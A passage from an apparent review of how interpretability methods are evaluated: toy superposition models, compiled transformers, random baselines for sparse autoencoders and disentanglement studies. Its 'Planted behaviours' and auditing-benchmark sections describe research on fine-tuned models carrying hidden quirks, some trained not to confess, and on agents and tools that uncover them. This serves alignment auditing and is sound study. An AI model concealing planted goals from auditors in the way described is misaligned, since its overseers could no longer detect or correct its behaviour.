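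Bhagat and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the network's advantage to noise in the residual stream. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, but a typical pair still has a cosine of about 0.03 in size. Each output therefore picks up small amounts of all the other inputs, which the MLP has to cancel. What the MLP really has to compute is

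$$\text{ReLU}(x_i) + \sum_j M_{ij}\, x_j, \qquad M = I - W_E W_E^\top$$

where the rows of $W_E$ are the random directions. They called $M$ the mixing matrix.

Next, they removed the residual stream and trained a plain one-layer network on this target directly. It behaved like the original, even when they replaced $M$ with a random symmetric matrix, so they could now vary the mixing alone. As they increased the mixing from zero, the loss at first fell almost linearly. When they set $M$ to zero, the network no longer beat the obvious solution.

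The remaining explanation, which Braun and colleagues had favoured, was that the mixing only helped training find a good solution that would also work without it. To test this, Bhagat and colleagues trained a network with mixing and then continued its training on the clean target. The loss immediately rose to the level of the obvious solution or above. The weights also suggested that the solution depended on the mixing, since the neurons' directions lay mostly in a 50-dimensional subspace determined by $M$. Weights that they built from $M$ without training also beat the obvious solution, though by less than the trained weights did. How the mixing makes the task easier is still only partly understood.

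Here, unlike in the causal case, the network under study exploited the flaw, and APD may have described that network correctly. But the experiment was meant to show that APD could separate 100 ReLUs sharing 50 neurons, and the network's low loss was no longer evidence that it contained them. The random directions kept the inputs from lining up with the stream's coordinates, so a step that hid one cue also introduced the noise that caused this problem.

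A network trained on the clean target learns half the functions and ignores the others, so removing the mixing is not enough to repair the testbed. Training on the fourth power of the error instead of the square has since worked. Errors of 0 and 1 give the same total loss as two errors of 0.71 when squared, but twice as much when raised to the fourth power, so ignoring half the inputs is no longer an advantage. The resulting network handles all 100 inputs about equally well, and each input activates its own set of five to seven neurons. Because the mixing is absent, the network's advantage over the obvious solution must come from sharing neurons.

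### Compiled transformers

The cue in Tracr's models is easier to see. The variables line up with the axes of the residual stream, so someone can look for them by reading one coordinate at a time. The table shows two coordinates on the input "x a c x" for the earlier program, which computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x".

| | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate holding `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
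| Coordinate holding `frac_prevs` | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| First coordinate after a 45° rotation | 1.41 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 1.06 |
| Second coordinate after a 45° rotation | 0 | 0.35 | 0.24 | −0.35 |

The top two rows match lines of the program and the bottom two don't. The rotated network still computes the same outputs if one also rotates the weights that read from and write to the stream. Lindner and colleagues warn that the alignment makes compiled models easy to interpret by inspection, and they suggest rotation as a simple fix.

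Rotation would affect only some methods. Activation patching that overwrites an attention head's entire output gives the same result before and after rotation, so its success on a compiled model can't depend on the choice of axes. However, a method that scores coordinates one by one could fail completely.

Rotated variables are still perpendicular to one another, and compression is a way to remove that convenience as well. The projection that Lindner and colleagues trained for this is a single matrix $W$ between $D$ dimensions and $d$, and they froze all the compiled weights. The model applies $W$ whenever it writes to the stream and $W^\top$ whenever it reads from it. Training minimised the sum of two errors:

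$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}} + \sum_{\text{layers } i} \big(h_i(x) - \hat{h}_{W,i}(x)\big)^2$$

The first is the error in the final output. The second compares each layer's output in the compiled model, $h_i$, with the corresponding output in the compressed model, to push the compressed model toward the same intermediate steps.

Compression could reduce the fraction program's stream from 14 dimensions to 6 without hurting performance. With 8 dimensions, the compressed model discarded the coordinates for "a" and "c", which the program doesn't need, and packed the codes for token positions into overlapping directions. The input code for "x" and the variable `is_x`, which carry nearly the same information, shared part of their space. But the variables that matter most to the program, including `is_x` and `frac_prevs`, mostly had their own dimensions. Compression at this level therefore makes the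 test harder mainly for the variables an investigator cares least about.

Stronger compression may not help, because it can make the answer key incorrect, as it did for the sorting program. The compressed model's layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the compiled model's. The compiled model stores each token's target position with one coordinate per possible position, while the compressed model seems to store it as a single number. A method that correctly reported the single number would be marked wrong if its answer were checked against the program.

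Compiled models certainly contain the cue. It is only plausible that any particular method's score depends on it, because Lindner and colleagues studied how compression changes the models and did not compare interpretability methods before and after compression. Comparing methods before and after rotation would be cleaner, since rotation leaves both the computation and the program's variables intact.

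### Planted behaviours

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow subject can leave traces that the planted behaviour doesn't require. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) looked for such traces in 33 fine-tuned models, based on seven public models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents. Six were trained on harmful material such as risky financial advice, six were trained to play a guessing game about a secret word, and one had developed a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers.

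The researchers ran each model and its original on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text. They recorded the middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens, subtracted the original's from the fine-tuned model's, and averaged over the passages:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \text{mean}\big(h_j^{\text{fine-tuned}} - h_j^{\text{original}}\big), \qquad j = 1, \dots, 5$$

The passages were unrelated to the planted behaviours and had little in common with each other. Averaging over them therefore removes most of what is specific to any one passage and leaves a constant shift that appears in the fine-tuned model even on unrelated text.

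They interpreted the shift in two main ways. The first, Patchscope, inserts the vector into a prompt that asks the model to repeat a token, and the model's answer shows which words the vector resembles. Depending on the model, 20% to 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning. For the cat-loving model, the tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", although its training data contained only numbers. The second, steering, adds the vector to the activations while the model writes. Steered models wrote text that resembled their training data.

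Minder and colleagues gave these activation results to an agent based on GPT-5. The agent identified the broad objective of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models when it could also send five prompts to the fine-tuned model and the original, and for 82% when it could send none. An agent without the activation results did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. A method tested on such models could therefore appear to uncover a hidden behaviour when it had only detected the subject of the training data.

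Minder and colleagues suspected overfitting. If every training document is about cake baking, a model can predict all of them a little better by permanently shifting its activations towards cake baking. They tested this by resetting each fine-tuned model's activations to the original model's values, but only along the direction of the shift. The models then predicted their training documents less well, but two of the three became better at predicting ordinary web text, as one would expect if the shift was a form of overfitting. The third became slightly worse at this, but it also did when they reset comparable random directions.

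They then tried to remove the cue by adding web text to the fine-tuning data, which included 40,000 documents about the false facts. Even 4,000 samples of web text reduced the trace substantially. With 40,000, no agent averaged more than 2 on a five-point scale, where 2 meant identifying the general topic. However, the models also absorbed the false facts less well. This drop was largest for Llama 3.2 1B, whose trace fell to the baseline with only 4,000 added samples. The trace may therefore have become harder to read partly because the behaviour was weaker, and a clean test would have to hold the strength of the behaviour constant.

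### Auditing benchmarks after the discovery

Two benchmarks from 2026 address this problem by varying how they plant the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues cite the readable traces as a reason for training some AuditBench models on documents and others on example conversations. They also trained the models not to confess, using a weaker and a stronger version of this training. An investigator agent then looked for the hidden behaviour, either just by chatting with the model or with the help of a tool. With the weaker training against confession, tools that read or alter activations raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models, but only from 33.5% to 34.4% on conversation-trained ones. With the stronger training, these tools lowered the success rate by almost four percentage points on both kinds of model.

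Readable traces in document-trained models would produce this pattern, but so could other causes. Document-trained models confess more readily, and the tool that worked best on them has the model continue many pieces of raw text, without using its activations. AuditBench also doesn't match the models on how strongly they show the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models may be easier to audit than ones in which a behaviour emerged more diffusely.

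Szablewski and colleagues did control for strength. They trained 61 models with seven recipes and adjusted the learning rate and amount of data until models with the same quirk showed it at similar rates, mostly within six percentage points of a reference model. The quirks still varied widely in how easily interpretability tools could read them. One of these tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. When they mixed equal amounts of quirk-related and unrelated data, the oracle's accuracy fell substantially in two of eight comparisons, rose in two, and hardly changed in four. This contradicts the idea that mixing reliably removes the cue, but it only partly contradicts Minder and colleagues. Readings from the logit lens, which translates activations directly into words and is closer to the 2025 method, did tend to become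 less informative.

Two other recipes had larger effects. In one, Szablewski and colleagues edited the data for a stage of the original model's own training and repeated that stage, so that the model learned the quirk along with everything else. These models were almost always the hardest or second hardest to interpret with the oracle and with steering. In the other, they trained a clean model of a different family on the outputs of a model with the quirk. The oracle identified the quirk in 16.3% of trials on these student models, compared with 41.1% on directly trained models of the same family. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that a student learns the quirk from its teacher's ordinary-sounding answers, without being trained on the odd documents that planted it.

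This is the closest equivalent so far, for planted behaviours, to the check on simulated causal graphs. It shows that a tool's score depends on cues that the behaviour doesn't require. The evidence comes from three harmless quirks in models with about a billion parameters, and a behaviour might show up differently in a larger model.

Another approach is to measure the trace before using a model as a test. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) turned the 2025 procedure into a score, where 1 means none of the surfaced tokens relate to the planted behaviour. They planted demographic biases in a model that answers medical questions, such as a tendency to choose rheumatoid arthritis as the diagnosis for women. Every recipe without added chat data scored at least 0.989, while some cake-baking models that Szablewski and colleagues had trained on documents scored about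 0.75 to 0.78. The medical models had learned only which answer to choose, with no long texts on one subject to predict, and their training included matched cases without the demographic cue. This may have made them less likely to acquire a constant shift.

These medical models had no trace for chat data to remove, and adding it introduced a new cue. Mixing made the models' written reasoning easier to tell apart from the original model's in all six comparisons. With one chat dataset, 11.1% of their answers used bullet points, against 1.5% for the original. Wang and colleagues therefore advise against mixing unless there is another reason for it, whereas Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much as possible without losing the behaviour. A builder can reconcile these recommendations by measuring the trace first and mixing in other data only if there is one.

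Wang and colleagues also found that careless training can make a test too hard. Across 19 of the models from Szablewski and colleagues, the logit lens revealed more about the quirk in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.76. Wang and colleagues' own models showed no uniform pattern. Those with the race bias revealed more when they had kept more medical accuracy, but those with the gender bias revealed less when they had kept more conversational ability. These are correlations, but they suggest that a low score on a damaged model could reflect the damage rather than the quality of the tool.

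None of these comparisons shows how readable a behaviour is when nobody planted it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which also scores tools by how much they help an agent, says it is unclear whether gains on implanted behaviours carry over to naturally occurring ones. Minder and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. Their procedure found little or no trace of broad chat training, and a weaker, only partly readable trace of training on a specialised but more realistic domain.

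## What do random baselines reveal about a benchmark?

To remove a cue, a researcher must first suspect it. A random baseline can expose a misleading score even when nobody knows what is inflating it. The researcher runs a procedure that cannot have found the right answer, usually by replacing part of the method or part of the network with random numbers, and compares its score with the method's. If the two are close, the method's score doesn't show that it found the answer. (Sortnregress played a similar role for causal graphs, although it sorts by variance instead of guessing.)

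An SAE that scores no better than a random one may still have found many true features, if the score depends on something both have. The comparison also needs a baseline that could not have found the answer, and some baselines described as random can learn a good deal.

### How close random directions come

For feature recovery, one can calculate the chance level directly. The mean max cosine similarity gives each planted feature its best match among all the latents, and with thousands of latents, one of them will point roughly the right way by luck. Take one fixed direction in $n$ dimensions and $m$ random ones. The cosine between the fixed direction and a random one is a single coordinate of a random unit vector. The squares of all $n$ coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in size. When $n$ is large, the coordinates are close to normally distributed, and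 the probability that one of them exceeds $t$ is roughly $e^{-nt^2/2}$. About $m\,e^{-nt^2/2}$ of the $m$ cosines therefore exceed $t$, and this number drops to one at

$$t \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln m}{n}}$$

The formula gives 0.40 for 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, and 0.15 for 4,096 latents in the 768 dimensions of SynthSAEBench. The true averages are slightly lower, nearer 0.35 and 0.13. The result depends much more on the number of dimensions than on the number of latents, and doubling the 4,096 latents raises it by less than 0.01. The approximation is inaccurate in two dimensions, the size of the smallest toy models, but a direct calculation gives an average best cosine of 0.79 for five random directions. A mean max cosine similarity of 0.8 would therefore be strong evidence of recovery in 768 dimensions but almost no evidence in two.

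### Freezing half of an autoencoder

On a real language model nobody can measure recovery, so researchers rely on indirect scores, and no simple formula gives the chance level for those. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, estimated it by training SAEs with one half held at or near random values. They built three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** every latent's direction stays at its random starting value, while the encoder learns when the latent should fire.
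- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
- **Frozen encoder:** each latent reads the activations along a fixed random direction, while the firing thresholds and the decoder learn.

They trained these baselines and ordinary SAEs on 500 million tokens of web text, using activations from two openly available models, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3-8B. On Gemma, each SAE had 73,728 latents for 2,304 activation dimensions.

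Besides explained variance, they used three scores. For interpretability, one language model described what makes a latent fire, and another used the description to predict whether the latent would fire on each of 100 passages, half of which activated it. For sparse probing, they picked the latent that best separated two classes of text, such as positive and negative sentiment, and measured how accurately a classifier using only that latent could tell the classes apart. Guessing scores 0.5 on both. For causal editing, they copied selected latent values from, for example, "Tokyo" to "Paris" so that the model would place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. This score averages how often the targeted fact changed and how often the other facts stayed the same.

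In the headline comparison, the baselines scored about as well as fully trained SAEs: 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. But these scores come from two different baselines. The soft-frozen decoder produced the interpretability and editing scores but reached only 0.66 on probing. The frozen decoder produced the probing score but reached only 0.55 on editing.

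It is also doubtful whether the soft-frozen decoder counts as random. Korznikov and colleagues argue that it has practically no chance of representing a real feature. A latent can reach a feature only if the feature lies within cosine 0.8 of the latent's starting direction, and they put the probability that this happens for any latent below $10^{-315}$. That calculation concerns exact matches, though. A direction with cosine 0.8 to its start has the form

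$$d = 0.8\,d_0 + 0.6\,u$$

where $d_0$ is the starting direction and $u$ is a unit vector perpendicular to it. Training is free to choose $u$. If $u$ ends up pointing at a real feature perpendicular to $d_0$, the latent has a cosine of 0.6 with that feature, whereas the best of 73,728 random directions would reach only about 0.10. The soft-frozen decoder can therefore learn a rough version of the answer, and its scores don't show what an SAE achieves without finding features.

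Korznikov and colleagues also tried tighter limits. The table combines those results with the results for the fully trained SAE and the strictly frozen decoder, all for one type of SAE at one layer of Gemma. The second column gives the length of the component that training can set.

| Minimum cosine with the start | Free component | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
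| None (fully trained) | Unrestricted | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (frozen decoder) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

(The frozen decoder here starts from evenly spread random directions. The version behind the 0.69 for probing draws them to match the covariance of real activations.)

Explained variance and causal editing scores both drop sharply when the directions cannot move at all, which suggests that the small free component accounts for much of the performance. The smaller differences in editing could be noise, since scores varied by 0.03 to 0.05 between training runs.

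The same geometry weakens another piece of evidence in the paper. Korznikov and colleagues tracked one SAE through training. A tenth of the way through, its explained variance had already reached 0.82, against 0.86 at the end, while its directions' cosines with their starting values still clustered near 0.8. The researchers suggest that SAEs gain most of their reconstruction through very small adjustments. But at a cosine of 0.8, training has contributed a component of length 0.6, which isn't very small.

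Sparse probing doesn't follow the free component, and here the paper's case is stronger. The frozen encoder is the better test because the probing score depends on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines, and the frozen decoder came with a fully trained encoder. The frozen encoder scored 0.64, which is about 60% of the trained SAE's margin over guessing. This is partly the same luck that raises the best cosine, since among 73,728 random latents, some will happen to track almost any concept fairly well. Only the trained SAE's remaining lead of 0.08 can count as evidence that its encoder learned something useful for this task.

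For interpretability, the frozen encoder did not come close to the trained SAE. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7.

The causal editing comparison has a separate weakness outside that one layer. An edit that does nothing scores about 0.5 because it leaves all the other facts intact. At a later layer of Gemma, trained SAEs scored 0.51 and the baselines 0.49 to 0.51. On Llama, trained SAEs scored 0.53 and the baselines 0.48 to 0.52. In both cases, the baselines were close to the trained SAEs mainly because neither could edit much.

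Korznikov and colleagues write that their baselines "match" trained SAEs, which is too strong. Trained SAEs had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons, and they scored significantly higher on probing in 21 and on editing in 20. With three training runs per setting, the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the two are equal. The paper shows that a respectable probing score requires much less learning than one might assume, and Korznikov and colleagues present it as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs. Their practical advice remains sound even without the soft-frozen decoder. Anyone who proposes a new kind of SAE should also train frozen versions on the same data and report the gap for each score separately.

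### Autoencoders trained on random networks

Frozen SAEs help to show what the method itself contributes. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, left the SAE alone and randomised the network. They used the Pythia family of language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on several versions of each:

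- the ordinary trained model;
- a model with every weight matrix replaced by Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance;
- the same, but with the original token embeddings (the vectors that encode the tokens at the input);
- the model as it was before any training;
- a control, which was the trained model with a fresh random vector for every occurrence of every token, so that the same word never looked the same twice.

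The researchers trained each SAE on 100 million tokens and sampled 100 latents from it. They had a 70-billion-parameter language model write an explanation of each latent. The same model then used each explanation to judge whether the latent fires on the tokens marked in a passage.

For the largest model, the random networks' scores overlapped with the trained network's across the layers, while the control scored near chance. The random and trained networks were also usually much closer to each other in explained variance than either was to the control. In the smallest models, however, the random networks scored lower on interpretability than the trained ones.

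A random network still receives real text and gives each token a consistent vector. The control lacks only that consistency, and its scores collapsed even though its weights were fully trained. High scores therefore seem to depend heavily on latents recognising particular tokens. Heap and colleagues found direct signs of this when they measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained networks the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if later features are more abstract. In random networks most latents responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. A latent that fires only on "Paris" is easy to describe and predict, so it can get a high interpretability score even if the network has learned nothing.

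It is less obvious why this structure survives many layers of random weights. Heap and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the input is already in superposition and random layers preserve it. Suppose an input has the form $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are feature directions and only a few entries of $z$ are large. Multiplying by any matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

which is the same sparse $z$ with new directions, so an SAE can look for it as before. The second explanation is that random layers make their inputs sparser. When Heap and colleagues passed ordinary word vectors through a small random MLP, SAEs could describe the outputs with sparser codes than the inputs at the same explained variance. They did not determine which explanation matters more for transformers.

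On either explanation, the SAE may be describing the random network correctly, since such a network passes on the structure of its input. The mistake would be to attribute the latents to training. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained transformers, and they cite an earlier study of chess-playing models in which SAEs extracted considerably better structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that language may be unusual because its concepts are often tied to rare words, whereas a chess concept such as a knight fork need not appear so sparsely in the input. If so, the random-network baseline is most necessary for language models, where simple properties of the input look like interpretable features even without training.

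### When two runs agree

Another common argument for SAE features is that they are reproducible. If SAEs trained from different random starting points learn the same directions, those directions presumably come from the network and not from the starting point. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) want researchers to report this consistency as a standard score. Consistency also has a chance level, because even two dictionaries of random directions have best-match cosines above zero.

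In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu calculated this chance level from the expected maximum of many random cosines, and the result agreed with simulated dictionaries to within 0.03%. Liu then tracked SAEs trained on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction error stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Agreement between runs was still indistinguishable from chance then, but it kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs until it reached 0.73, or 2.44 times the random level. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports a similar pattern when computing is limited, where reconstruction could look finished while the similarity between runs was within 1.5% of random. Someone who stopped training when the loss levelled off could therefore end up with a dictionary that agrees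 with another run's about as much as chance would predict.

Scores given as multiples of chance are hard to compare when the chance levels differ. In the arithmetic transformer, 0.73 is 2.44 times chance, so chance is about 0.30 and no SAE could exceed 3.3 times chance. On Pythia-410M, which has 1,024 dimensions, Liu reports 4.3 to 4.7 times chance, but the chance level is much lower there. For 4,096 latents it would be roughly 0.13, so 4.5 times chance would be about 0.57, a looser match than 0.73.

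Agreement above chance does not guarantee that two SAE runs learned the same features. When Liu restarted inactive latents during training, agreement jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10 and later fell below the level of runs without restarts. Liu attributes the jump to the training procedure. This may be because common restart procedures point inactive latents at inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly, so two runs on the same data could copy some of the same inputs.

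Chance calculations of this kind usually assume that random directions are spread evenly, but real activations vary far more along some directions than others. If two dictionaries both lay within the same 100 of 768 dimensions, the chance level for 4,096 latents would be 0.41 instead of 0.15. Two runs could then look far more alike than chance just because both had learned where the activations vary most. A stricter baseline draws random directions with the covariance of the real activations. Matching the covariance alone raised the explained variance of Korznikov and colleagues' frozen decoder from 0.43 to 0.57.

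Poor agreement between runs is also ambiguous. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that latents that fail to reappear in a second run can still reflect a low-dimensional structure that both runs recover but divide up differently.

Reporting the random figure beside the real one takes little space and shows how easily a criterion is met by chance. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) trains SAEs on a network that predicts deaths in hospital, and counts two latents from different runs as similar if they share at least two of three clinical variables. This was true of 77% of matched pairs but only 1.2% of random ones.

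### Random latents in patching experiments

An intervention effect above zero proves little, because changing almost any latent will alter a network's output slightly. This matters because researchers often treat intervention as the stronger test, one that shows whether the network uses a latent. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* compares each effect with the effect of patching randomly chosen other latents from the same SAE. Its network is a small MLP that forecasts implied volatility, the size of future price swings that option prices suggest. The researchers know which market variables ought to matter, so they can check the SAE's concepts against a list of those variables.

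The usual procedure, which matched latents to known variables by correlation and kept those that recurred across runs, found five families of concepts. Only one family, which describes how far an option's agreed price is from the current market price, passed the comparison with random latents. Patching its latents changed the forecast 4.49 times as much as patching random ones. Four other variables could be read from the SAE's latents with moderate accuracy ($R^2$ between 0.27 and 0.49 on held-out data), but single latents for them had no more effect than random latents, and in some cases less. The paper concludes that the concepts an SAE encodes differ from those the network uses.

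That conclusion is slightly stronger than the test supports. The random latents come from a trained SAE, so the network may use many of them too, and failing to beat them shows only that a latent is no more important than average. A concept spread over several latents could also matter to the network even though each latent has a small effect. The comparison does rule out the original inference that a stable correlation and a visible effect show that the network especially relies on a concept.

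### What a null must keep and what it must remove

A null is useful when it differs from the real experiment only in the factor the claim is about. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift* gives an example. To track how features move during fine-tuning, researchers often fit an SAE at each checkpoint, starting from the previous checkpoint's SAE. Any change between two SAEs could come from the model or from the SAE's extra training. The null step repeats that extra training with the same recipe on activations from the unchanged model, so any movement it produces is due to retraining. Comparing the SAE with a random dictionary would not have separated the two causes.

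The right null therefore depends on the claim:

| Claim | What the null should keep | What it should remove |
|---|---|---|
| The learned directions match the planted features | Number of directions, dimensions and covariance | Everything else learned about the directions |
| The latents reflect computation that the network learned | Text, token embeddings, architecture and scale of the weights | The learned arrangement of the weights |
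| The network especially relies on this latent | Network, SAE and patching procedure | The selection of the latent for its concept |
| Features moved during fine-tuning | The retraining of the SAE | The change in the model |

A null is too easy to beat if it removes too much, and too hard to beat if it removes too little. If Heap and colleagues had used only their control with inconsistent token vectors, the trained network would have beaten it easily, and the network's interpretability scores would have looked like evidence of learned computation. The soft-frozen decoder removes too little, and can match a trained SAE partly because it has learned some of the same things. When it is unclear how much to remove, researchers can vary the amount, as Korznikov and colleagues did with the cosine limit, and see at what point the score falls.

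## What did synthetic image datasets teach about recovering hidden factors?

A method can beat every random baseline because of a coincidence in the test data. This happened in research on disentangled representations, which has a similar aim to SAEs. Researchers assumed that a few independent factors, such as an object's shape, size and position, generate each image. They wanted a network that, given only the images, would represent each factor in a separate coordinate.

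They mostly tested such networks on rendered images. Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017) made *dSprites* as a "unit test" of disentanglement. Each image shows a white square, ellipse or heart on a black background, in one of 6 sizes, 40 orientations, and 32 positions along each axis. Every combination occurs exactly once, which makes 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280 images, so the factors are perfectly independent. The images contain no noise. Another common dataset, Shapes3D, has 480,000 coloured images of an object in a room. Its six factors are the colours of the floor, wall and object, and the object's size, shape and orientation.

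The leading methods were versions of the variational autoencoder (VAE). For each image, the encoder outputs a mean $\mu_j$ and a noise variance $\sigma_j^2$ for every coordinate $j$. The network draws each coordinate from the normal distribution with that mean and variance, and a decoder rebuilds the image from the result. With squared error, training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \frac{\beta}{2} \sum_j \left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - \log \sigma_j^2 - 1\right)$$

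The second term pulls each coordinate towards a standard normal distribution, so it heavily penalizes a coordinate with very little noise. Versions with a larger weight $\beta$ on this term are called β-VAEs. Other versions add terms that push the coordinates towards statistical independence. None of these models has a sparsity penalty like an SAE's, and their decoders are non-linear networks.

One widely used score is the mutual information gap (MIG). For each factor $v_k$, it takes the coordinate that carries the most information about the factor, subtracts the information in the runner-up, and divides by the factor's entropy $H(v_k)$:

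$$\text{MIG} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{I(v_k; z_{\text{best}}) - I(v_k; z_{\text{second}})}{H(v_k)}$$

The size of the shape contributes 1 if one coordinate determines it and no other carries any information about it. Size contributes 0 if two coordinates are equally informative about it, even when together they determine it completely.

### Why the images cannot identify the factors

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee a disentangled answer from the images alone. Two factors are enough to follow the argument. Let size $s$ and position $p$ be independent standard normal variables, and turn the axes by 45 degrees:

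$$u = \frac{s + p}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{p - s}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Both new variables have variance 1. Their covariance is half of $\text{Var}(p) - \text{Var}(s)$, which is zero, and jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent. So $u$ and $v$ are independent standard normals, like $s$ and $p$.

Now take two generators. One draws $s$ and $p$ and renders the image $g(s, p)$. The other draws $u$ and $v$, converts them to a size and a position, and renders the same picture:

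$$g\left(\frac{u - v}{\sqrt{2}},\ \frac{u + v}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

The two generators produce the same images with the same frequencies. But the second generator's factors are $u$ and $v$, and changing either one alters both size and position. A method given only images cannot distinguish the two generators, so its output mixes the factors of at least one of them.

Using factors that are not Gaussian does not solve the problem, because one can stretch each factor's distribution into a normal one, rotate, and stretch back. Locatello and colleagues showed that for any two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many completely mixed alternatives fit the data equally well. They left open that a method could succeed in practice if it favours certain solutions and the data happen to match that preference, and they asked researchers to state such preferences openly.

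They also trained more than 12,000 models, covering six methods, six regularisation strengths, 50 random seeds and seven datasets. On average, the method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, leaving 41% to the seed. In many cases, a model with a poor setting scored higher than one with a good setting because of a lucky seed.

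Users also had no reliable way to recognise the lucky runs without labels, because reconstruction error and other label-free measures showed no consistent relationship with the disentanglement scores. Locatello and colleagues then tested whether settings chosen on labelled data would transfer. They picked the setting that scored best with one seed and compared it with a randomly chosen model on another seed. The chosen setting did at least as well 80.7% of the time when the dataset and the score stayed the same, but only 59.3% of the time on a different dataset. When the score changed too, the figure fell to 54.9%, hardly better than chance.

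The choice of score also adds uncertainty. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), a longer study with over 14,000 models, found that the scores differ systematically. Some measure how the coordinates respond when one factor is changed, while others, including MIG, are calculated from a table of how each coordinate relates to each factor.

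### An accidental preference for certain axes

The theorem makes the field's successes puzzling. A β-VAE could reach an MIG of about 0.6 on Shapes3D, while an ordinary autoencoder, in which nothing favors one set of axes over another, scored 0.06. Something in the VAE favored particular axes, often ones that matched the hidden factors.

Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, traced the choice of axes to the standard encoder's practice of adding noise to each coordinate independently, which is a computational convenience. Because the noise is independent, rotating the representation changes the loss. The noise could in principle be correlated across coordinates, and then rotation would make no difference.

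They illustrated this with a decoder that turns two coordinates into three outputs:

$$(x, y) \mapsto (4x + y,\ -3x + y,\ 5x - y)$$

Noise in $x$ and $y$ causes an expected squared error of $50\sigma_x^2 + 3\sigma_y^2$, because $4^2 + 3^2 + 5^2 = 50$ and $1^2 + 1^2 + 1^2 = 3$. The loss penalises precision, which can be treated as a requirement that the product of the two noise variances equal, say, 1. The error is then smallest, at about 24.5, when $x$ is precise and $y$ is noisy. After a 45-degree rotation of the coordinates, the coefficients become 30.5 and 22.5. Both coordinates now affect the error by similar amounts, so favouring one helps little, and the smallest possible error is about 52.4. Without noise, the two versions would reconstruct the data equally well.

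More generally, the loss is lowest when the coordinates change the output in perpendicular directions. Principal component analysis (PCA) also finds perpendicular directions, starting with the one of greatest variance. In a non-linear VAE, the loss favours perpendicular directions locally, for small changes around each image. Rolínek and colleagues confirmed the role of the noise by allowing it to be correlated across coordinates. The disentanglement score of a β-VAE on dSprites then fell from 0.33 to 0.12, close to the 0.09 of an ordinary autoencoder.

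A VAE can find the factors if they happen to be the local principal components of the images. This is fairly likely in rendered scenes. In Shapes3D, for example, the colours of the wall and the object affect different pixels, so the changes they cause are perpendicular.

### Changing the images but not the factors

Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, tested this explanation by disturbing the match between factors and principal components. They trained a β-VAE several times and kept the run that separated the factors best and the run that mixed them most. Then they trained another network to add a faint pattern to each image based on its factors. They trained this network to make the images easier to reconstruct from the mixed run's coordinates and harder from the separated run's. Every combination of factors still had its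 own image, and no pixel changed by more than 0.1 on dSprites or 0.175 on Shapes3D.

As a control, they added random noise of the same maximum size. The table gives the average MIG over ten seeds. SlowVAE and PCL learn from sequences of images rather than single images, and PCL is the only method in the table that is not a VAE.

| Method | Shapes3D: original | Altered | Noise | dSprites: original | Altered | Noise |
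|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
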